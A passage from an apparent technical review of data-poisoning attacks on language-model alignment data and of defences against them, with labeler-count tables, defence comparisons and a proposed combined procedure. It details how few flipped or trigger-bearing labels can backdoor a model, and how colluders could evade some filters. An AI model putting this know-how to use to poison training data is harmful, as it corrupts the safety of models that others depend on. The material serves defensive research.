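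*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, by Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), shows how much the result depends on access to the prompts. They trained three 7-billion-parameter language models with DPO on 42,537 comparisons from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. In tests where the altered comparisons also contained a hidden trigger in the prompt, changing 0.5% of the comparisons, about 212, had roughly the same effect as changing 4% to 5% at random.

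On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of one model's answers to prompts containing the trigger. The average was 3.4 after changing a chosen 0.5% of the labels and 2.9 after changing a random 5%. Without a trigger, the same approach required changing far more labels, and changing a chosen 25% had about the same effect as changing a random 50%.

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) started from the earlier attack that changed 5% of the labels to lengthen answers, and tried to get the same result with fewer changes on three language models.

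On a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 73,907 comparisons, the optimised version needed 8% to 13% fewer label changes and kept most or all of the effect. On HH-RLHF, it needed 20% to 30% fewer, but the effect weakened, and the smallest model's answers became 27% longer instead of 55%. Even the optimised version changed at least 3.5% of the labels.

Kusaka and colleagues also prove that, under ordinary training with fixed features, removing features never makes a given false reward harder to reach, as long as the remaining features can still express it. This complicates the case for the small feature set that RANSAC needs, because under ordinary training a smaller set can make the false rewards it can still express easier to plant.

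*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, by Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), studies much smaller cases, using a simplified form of DPO on parts of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In one test, changing seven of 50 labels (14%) produced a model about 19 times closer to the target than to the model trained on the original labels. Another test changed ten of 401 labels (2.5%).

The same paper proves that, in this simplified setting, each changed label can shift the training by only a bounded amount, so a few changes cannot reach a target that is far enough from the honest result. Yang and colleagues also summarise the theory in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), where an attacker adds comparisons and the number needed grows in proportion to the original dataset. RANSAC's breaking point is also a share of the labels, so defeating it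 on a larger dataset requires a larger coalition.

### How many labelers the changes would take

Whether a small group could supply these labels depends mainly on how many each person completes. The table compares labelers who complete about 25 each, the average in Nvidia's HelpSteer3 collection, with labelers who complete 1,000 each, which would take about a week at two minutes per comparison. The numbers of people are calculated from the reported shares, and the rows for Kusaka and colleagues use their largest reductions.

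| Experiment | Labels changed | Share | People, at 25 labels each | People, at 1,000 labels each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wu and colleagues, longer answers | 16,500 | 5% | 660 | 17 |
| Kusaka and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | 3,200 | 4.3% | 128 | 4 |
| Kusaka and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 5,600 | 3.5% | 224 | 6 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, with trigger | 212 | 0.5% | 9 | 1 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, no trigger | 10,600 | 25% | 425 | 11 |

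A handful of full-time labelers could therefore supply enough labels for several of these experiments. But in the experiments, the attacker could change any label in the dataset. If pairs are assigned at random, a group that supplies 5% of the labels would receive only about 5% of the pairs it most wants to change. The group would have to be much larger to reproduce the published results, or else make less effective changes.

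An attacker would face a different obstacle in the trigger experiment. One person could supply 212 labels, but adding a trigger requires control over the prompts. Such control is more plausible for someone who collects or edits the data, or where labelers write their own prompts.

### How a vote would respond to the same changes

The effects on language models described above come from training without a consensus filter, where even a small minority of planted labels can visibly change the model. To win RANSAC's vote, planted labels must be a majority on the disputed pairs.

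With an honest error rate of 0.2, a coalition needs 37.5% of the labels on those pairs. If it supplies 5% of the whole dataset and concentrates its labels perfectly, it can win with a false reward that reverses the target on up to about 13% of the pairs. With 0.5% of the dataset, the limit is about 1.3%. (These are calculations from the margin formula, not results of the experiments.)

A vote could therefore stop some attacks that work on ordinary training. Suppose a reward for longer answers contradicts the target on 30% of the pairs. If planted labels make up 5% of the dataset, they can supply at most 17% of the labels on those pairs, so the target would still win the vote. A milder preference for length that contradicts the target on only 10% of the pairs could win, because planted labels could supply half of the labels on those pairs.

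Hidden triggers are harder to filter out by voting. If the trigger appears only in the altered prompts, no honest labels contradict the false reward on those pairs. A reward that reverses its preferences only when the trigger is present would get all 212 planted votes and lose none of the honest ones. As with the drug doses, the attack works only if the reward model can represent the exception.

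## Defences that replace the assumption of scattered errors

RANSAC selects a false reward when wrong labels outnumber right ones on the disputed pairs. To prevent this, developers need information that the vote count leaves out. They might know who supplied each label, have a few labels they trust, know a limit on how many labels are false, or control who labels which pair.

### Labelers who deviate together

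The algorithm of Datar and colleagues, Byzantine Spectral Ranking, looks for groups of labelers whose answers depart from everyone else's in the same way. It handles one output at a time:

1. Choose labelers at random and have each of them compare the output with the same set of other outputs.
2. Add up each labeler's votes for the output, and find the median total.
3. Mark every labeler whose total is further from the median than a threshold.
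4. If the number of marked labelers reaches a limit, drop their votes on these comparisons. Otherwise keep everyone's.
5. Repeat the check with some of the comparisons counted in reverse, until every combination of reversals has had its turn.

After doing this for all the outputs, the algorithm computes scores from the remaining votes with a standard ranking method.

Each labeler has to make several comparisons because honest labelers also disagree on a single pair, so the check can't tell from one vote which side is dishonest. Over d comparisons, honest labelers' totals typically vary by about √d, while a coalition can shift its members' totals by an amount proportional to d. The median stays close to the honest average as long as honest labelers are the majority.

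Suppose 100 labelers, ten of them colluding, each compare an output with eight others of equal quality. Honest labelers usually give it about four wins, and the colluders give it none. In experiments, Datar and colleagues set the threshold at one plus the square root of the number of comparisons, here about 3.8 wins, and the limit at a twentieth of the labelers, here five. The check would normally mark all ten colluders and drop their votes. It would mark an honest labeler only for giving the output eight wins or none, which happens less than 1% of the time.

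Colluders could evade this version of the check. If each of them let the output win one comparison, and they spread these concessions evenly, at most two would give the same eight answers. No combination of reversals would then be likely to mark five labelers, and the coalition would keep three-quarters of its effect on the output's win rate. (This is a calculation for the example, and the paper's experiments don't include this strategy.)

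The algorithm leaves some dishonest labelers in place. Datar and colleagues argue that removing everyone who looks suspicious would also discard useful votes, so their algorithm removes only groups large enough to distort the scores.

Its guarantee for coalitions smaller than half the voters is weak in practice, because the error shrinks extremely slowly as the number of outputs grows. With the thresholds from the proof, the faster version wouldn't remove anyone until there were more than 10²¹ outputs, so the experiments used looser rules. In a simulation with 200 items and 100 votes per pair, the ranking method without the filter produced an almost random order when about 30% of the voters reversed their answers. The filter did worst when the coalition followed an arbitrary fixed order, but it still roughly halved the error in the scores. It also reduced the error in most tests on a survey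 in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi.

Few preference datasets could support this method as they stand, because it requires labeler identities and many comparisons of the same output by one person.

### Estimating each labeler's reliability

A gentler approach is to estimate how often each labeler is right and weight their labels accordingly. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do this while training a language model directly on preferences. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to the recorded label, and η the labeler's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

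w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

If a labeler's reliability η is 0.9 and the model assigns the label a probability of 0.7, w is 0.95. If the model assigns it only 0.1, w falls to 0.5, and the label has no net effect on training. If the labeler's reliability were 0.6, that same label would have a w of 0.14, so training would mostly treat it as reversed.

The method alternates between training the model, with weight w on the recorded label and 1 − w on the opposite one, and updating each labeler's reliability to the average w of their labels. In the main experiments, every labeler starts with a reliability of 0.9.

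Cao and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset that identifies its 227 labelers. An AI judge compared the trained models' answers with reference answers, adjusting for length. The method raised one language model's win rate from 36.7% with plain DPO to 41.1%, and another's from 28.8% to 31.8%. In a separate test with artificial noise, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. But the paper's main results come from datasets without labeler identities, where the method treats all the labels as coming from one person.

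The estimates become harmful when a coalition is the local majority. Suppose ten labelers judge a set of medical pairs. Six of them collude, and the other four are always right. If the model starts without an opinion, the estimated reliability of the honest labelers falls from 0.9 to 0.49 after five rounds and to 0.02 after seven, while that of the colluders rises above 0.99. Training then reverses the honest labels, so the coalition effectively gets all ten votes. (This simplified calculation assumes that the model learns one probability for all these pairs.)

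This happens because labels alone can't always separate preferences from error rates, as in the earlier example of flipped labels. The explanation that six people are reliable and four are always wrong fits the labels exactly as well as the truth, so the result depends on the starting values. Those values treat everyone as equally reliable, so the result matches the side with more labels.

Even a minority of labelers can win this way. If 40% of labelers collude and the honest ones have an error rate of 0.2, the false reward starts with 52% of the disputed labels, and the calculation again converges on it. Giving each labeler one vote, as in the earlier example with 20 disputed pairs per person, would have favoured the target reward.

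Coalition members who lie about 1% of their pairs also get about the same reliability estimates as other labelers, because they answer the rest honestly. Estimating reliability separately for each topic would expose them only if most labelers on that topic were honest, and each estimate would be based on fewer labels.

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. Their experiments start from language models that already give good answers, so part of the protection comes from what those models learned elsewhere.

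### Using a few trusted labels

A small number of trusted judgements can break the tie between two explanations that fit the labels equally well. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show that this works even when most raters are dishonest. In their setting, raters score single items, and a known share α of the raters are reliable. The rest may collude and may know how the reliable raters behave.

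Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are good, so they form one large cluster. If 30% of raters are reliable, at most three separate clusters of that size can exist. The project manager can personally rate a few items and see which cluster agrees with those ratings. Without these ratings, a dishonest majority could rate items the way reliable raters would if the items were shuffled, and the earlier impossibility argument would apply.

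Finding the clusters is difficult because two raters will rarely have scored the same items. The algorithm therefore estimates every rater's list of top items at once, under a constraint that favours a small number of distinct lists. It then averages the lists that agree best with the manager's ratings. The manager rates items only after everyone else has finished, so the dishonest raters can't adapt to those ratings.

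If there are as many raters as items, the number of ratings needed from each person does not grow with the number of items. Suppose 30% of raters are reliable and the goal is to find the better half of the items, with an average quality within 0.1 of the best possible. Ignoring an unspecified constant, the formula then requires about 800 ratings from the manager and about 700,000 from each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say the requirement for raters is probably not optimal. The proof also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors.

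If the reward is simple enough, RANSAC could supply the rival explanations with less effort. Developers could keep several candidates with high votes instead of only the winner, then ask trusted people to judge a random sample of the pairs on which two of them disagree. Exactly one of the two candidates is right about each such pair, so developers would choose the one that agrees with more of the trusted labels.

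The table shows how many pairs they would have to check for a 99% chance of choosing the better candidate. It assumes that one candidate matches the target reward on all the disputed pairs and that trusted labelers err independently. (These are calculations from the binomial distribution.)

| Error rate of trusted labels on the disputed pairs | Pairs to check |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 40% | about 130 |
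| 45% | about 540 |

These numbers do not depend on the size of the dataset or the coalition. In the drug-dose example, 13 checks would be enough to reject the false reward, even if the coalition had supplied every label on the 100 disputed pairs. But trusted people have to check only the disputed pairs. If those pairs make up 1% of the dataset, a random sample of the whole dataset would have to be about 100 times as large to include as many of them.

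More candidates require more checks, though not many more. With ten candidates and a 20% error rate, developers could hold nine contests in a row, with the winner of each facing the next candidate. With 21 checks per contest, or 189 in total, the target reward would win the final contest with probability above 99%.

Trusted labels can only choose among the candidates that RANSAC has drawn. If a coalition controls every label about drug doses, a correct candidate has to come from labels on other topics that share features with drug doses. The trusted labelers must also be right more often than wrong on the disputed pairs, so they can't share the bias that produced the false reward.

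### Learning error rates from clean data

*CleanRM* uses its trusted labels to estimate how often labels are wrong for each kind of answer. For each answer, a small network predicts two error rates: μ, the chance that a labeler marks a good answer as bad, and ν, the chance that a labeler marks a bad answer as good. With these rates, the method converts the recorded mark r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into an estimate of the true one:

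(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.2, a "good" mark becomes 1.14 and a "bad" mark becomes −0.29. These values are not meaningful for one answer, but their average over many answers is correct. For example, labelers would mark 90% of good answers as good, so the average value for good answers is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29, or 1.

To learn the rates, the method adjusts the network until the corrected marks match the clean ones for similar texts. It measures the match by optimal transport, the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into another. It then trains the reward model with a loss that makes the same correction. If the rates are right and μ + ν is below 1 for every answer, the expected loss equals the loss on clean labels.

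The experiments kept 5% of the training data clean and added errors whose frequency depended on the answer. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model predicts. R² is negative if the model does worse than always predicting the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
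| Best of 12 methods without clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best of 8 other methods with clean labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| *CleanRM* | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Access to clean labels made little difference by itself, since the best older methods did about equally well with and without them. The separate error rates seem to matter more. Replacing them with a single rate for all answers lowered R² on HelpSteer from 0.34 to 0.10. On UltraFeedback, R² stayed above 0.47 with only a fifth of the clean labels and error rates of 20%.

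Reward models trained this way also produced safer language models. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, one model scored 0.79 for safety, compared with 0.67 after ordinary reward training and 0.75 with the best competing method tested.

The simulated errors followed a smooth rule based on another model's predictions and did not imitate a coalition. A coalition with a majority on some topic could push μ + ν above 1 there, which the guarantee excludes. A random 5% sample could also miss much of a narrow attack, since it would include, on average, only five of 100 answers about drug doses. Checking disputed pairs would make better use of the same effort, but only after a filter has produced candidates that disagree about them.

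### A limit on the number of changed labels

Trim-K, a method from October 2026, assumes developers know an upper limit K on the number of reversed labels. It removes the K comparisons whose reversal could affect training most, whether or not anyone has reversed them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* develops Trim-K for DPO in which a frozen language model turns each answer into a fixed list of features.

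With fixed features, reversing a label always changes the training gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, by the same amount. That amount, the comparison's impact score, is proportional to the distance between the features of the two answers. It is the same for both possible labels, so an attacker can't hide a comparison by reversing it. Trim-K works in three steps:

1. Compute the impact score of every comparison.
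2. Remove the K comparisons with the highest scores.
3. Train on the rest.

A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight. Both versions can also penalize moving the model far from its starting point.

Unlike TRIM, which removes the points that fit worst, Trim-K does not use the labels to choose which comparisons stay.

Let N be the number of comparisons, S the sum of the K removed scores, and δ the highest score that remains. For any set of up to K reversals, the paper proves that the gradient differs from the one on the full clean dataset by at most

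(S + Kδ)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first term bounds the harm from removing clean comparisons, and the second bounds the effect of reversals among those that remain. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 1 and the rest have a score of 0.2. With K = 100, the terms are 0.12 and 0.02, for a total of 0.14. In ordinary training, 100 reversals could change the gradient by at most S/N, or 0.10. The bound for Trim-K is therefore higher than the bound for ordinary training, and the formulas imply that this is always true. This comparison is calculated from the paper's results. Trimming helps only if the clean comparisons it removes are similar enough to the rest that removing them does little harm.

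The main experiments used 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), with 30% of the labels reversed in each attack. The table shows how far each model's choices differed from those of a model trained on clean labels, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the two models' choices are identical. The targeted attack reversed a set of labels selected to jointly push training away from what a model would learn from clean labels.

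| Training method | No attack | Random reversals | Highest-impact reversals | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker reversed exactly the comparisons it removes. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence. It removed only 42% of the reversed comparisons, along with clean comparisons that might have opposed the attack. Adding the penalty reduced the damage considerably, but the penalty alone did almost as well.

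The rDPO method assumes that labels flip at the same rate everywhere. It did best against random reversals and worst against the targeted attack, which shows how much the assumption about errors matters.

The researchers also ran the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, using a version of the measure based on two answers per prompt instead of 100.

| Dataset | Reversed | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
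|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| | 20% | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.087 | 0.038 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| | 20% | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| | 20% | 0.049 | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.029 |

Trim-K without the penalty never clearly improved on ordinary DPO in these tests. The versions with the penalty helped when 20% of the labels were reversed but did more harm than the attack when only 5% were.

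Setting K too low invalidates the guarantee, but setting it too high also changes the trained model. With K set to 30% on clean SHP data, Trim-K caused a difference of 0.018 and the softer version 0.007. All of these figures measure how close a model is to the one trained on clean labels, not the quality of its answers.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) also assumes a known limit on reversed labels, but for a system that learns as the labels arrive. Its method gives less weight to a comparison when earlier data reveal little about the features that distinguish the two options, because one false label can do the most damage there. It sets this weight before receiving the label.

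Their bound on the system's total loss of performance includes a term proportional to the number of reversed labels. If that number is fixed, the term's effect per comparison approaches zero as comparisons accumulate. But a coalition that always supplies 10% of the labels reverses more of them as the dataset grows, so the bound on its average effect does not shrink. A known limit on reversed labels is therefore most useful when an attacker has a fixed amount of access, such as through a few stolen accounts that developers soon close.

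### Deciding who labels what

Developers can prevent some local majorities by assigning labelers to pairs at random. Suppose ten of 100 labelers collude, and five different labelers chosen at random judge each pair. The colluders then have about a 0.66% chance of holding at least three of the five labels on a given pair. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, that is about 66 pairs, scattered over topics that the colluders did not choose.

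The result is very different if labelers choose their own pairs. With 500 labels each, the ten colluders can supply all five labels on 1,000 pairs, or three of the five on 1,666.

Even with random assignment, a small group of labels can still favour the false reward, because honest mistakes also support it. The next table gives the chance that the false reward gets a majority of the labels on the disputed pairs, assuming a large workforce in which 10% collude.

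| Labels on the disputed pairs | Honest labelers never err | Honest error rate of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% | 14% |
| 25 | 1 in 6 million | 1% |
| 101 | below 10⁻²³ | about 1 in 700,000 |

If the reward model can pool labels across related pairs, 101 labels spread over those pairs therefore give strong protection, compared with the weak protection of five labels on a single pair. For rankings, developers should ensure that many comparisons cross every cut, since Agarwal and colleagues' theorem requires an uncorrupted majority on each one. They can't check every cut in a large dataset, but they can add comparisons between topics, prompts or sources that have few links.

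Some topics need specialists, so developers can't assign them to the whole workforce, but they can still limit a coalition by capping the number of labels each person supplies per topic. If the 100 drug-dose pairs receive five labels each and nobody may supply more than ten of the 500, ten colluders can supply at most 100, or 20%. That is well below the 37.5% they would need at an honest error rate of 0.2. This cap requires at least 50 qualified people. If developers can find only ten and four of them collude, no assignment rule will help.

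Caps also depend on knowing which accounts belong to the same person, because someone with several accounts can exceed them. Steinhardt and colleagues assign raters to items at random, then remove the excess assignments from any rater or item that has more than twice the intended number.

None of these rules protects against a bias that most labelers share, or against someone who changes the records afterwards.

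### Combining these defences with a consensus filter

The following procedure is an inference from the results above, and no published experiment appears to have tested it. It applies to rewards with few enough features for RANSAC to draw clean subsets.

1. Assign pairs at random, record who labels them, and cap each person's labels on each topic.
2. Draw small subsets, some from the whole dataset and some from individual labelers, and fit a candidate reward to each.
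3. Count votes both by label and by labeler, with each labeler's vote going to the candidate that agrees with more of their labels on the disputed pairs.
4. Keep several candidates with high votes that disagree with each other on a recognisable group of pairs.
5. Have trusted people, who don't know the earlier labels, judge random samples of the disputed pairs.
6. Select a candidate by these judgements, and send the labels that contradict it on clear pairs to review instead of deleting them.

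The fourth step is necessary because the candidates with the most votes may all be slight variants of the same false reward. In the drug-dose example, a coalition that controls all 100 disputed labels puts its reward only 100 votes ahead of the target in a dataset of 10,000. Keeping every candidate within about 2% of the highest vote would therefore normally retain a correct one, if RANSAC had drawn it. Grouping the disputed pairs by topic would show that the two candidates disagree about drug doses, and 13 trusted judgements would probably be enough to determine which is correct.

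The trusted judgements may also split almost evenly between two candidates. If the pairs are near-ties, either candidate may be good enough. If the trusted labelers agree on each pair but favour each candidate on about half the pairs, neither candidate is close to the target reward on those pairs. In that case, developers should draw more candidates or add features before discarding any labels.
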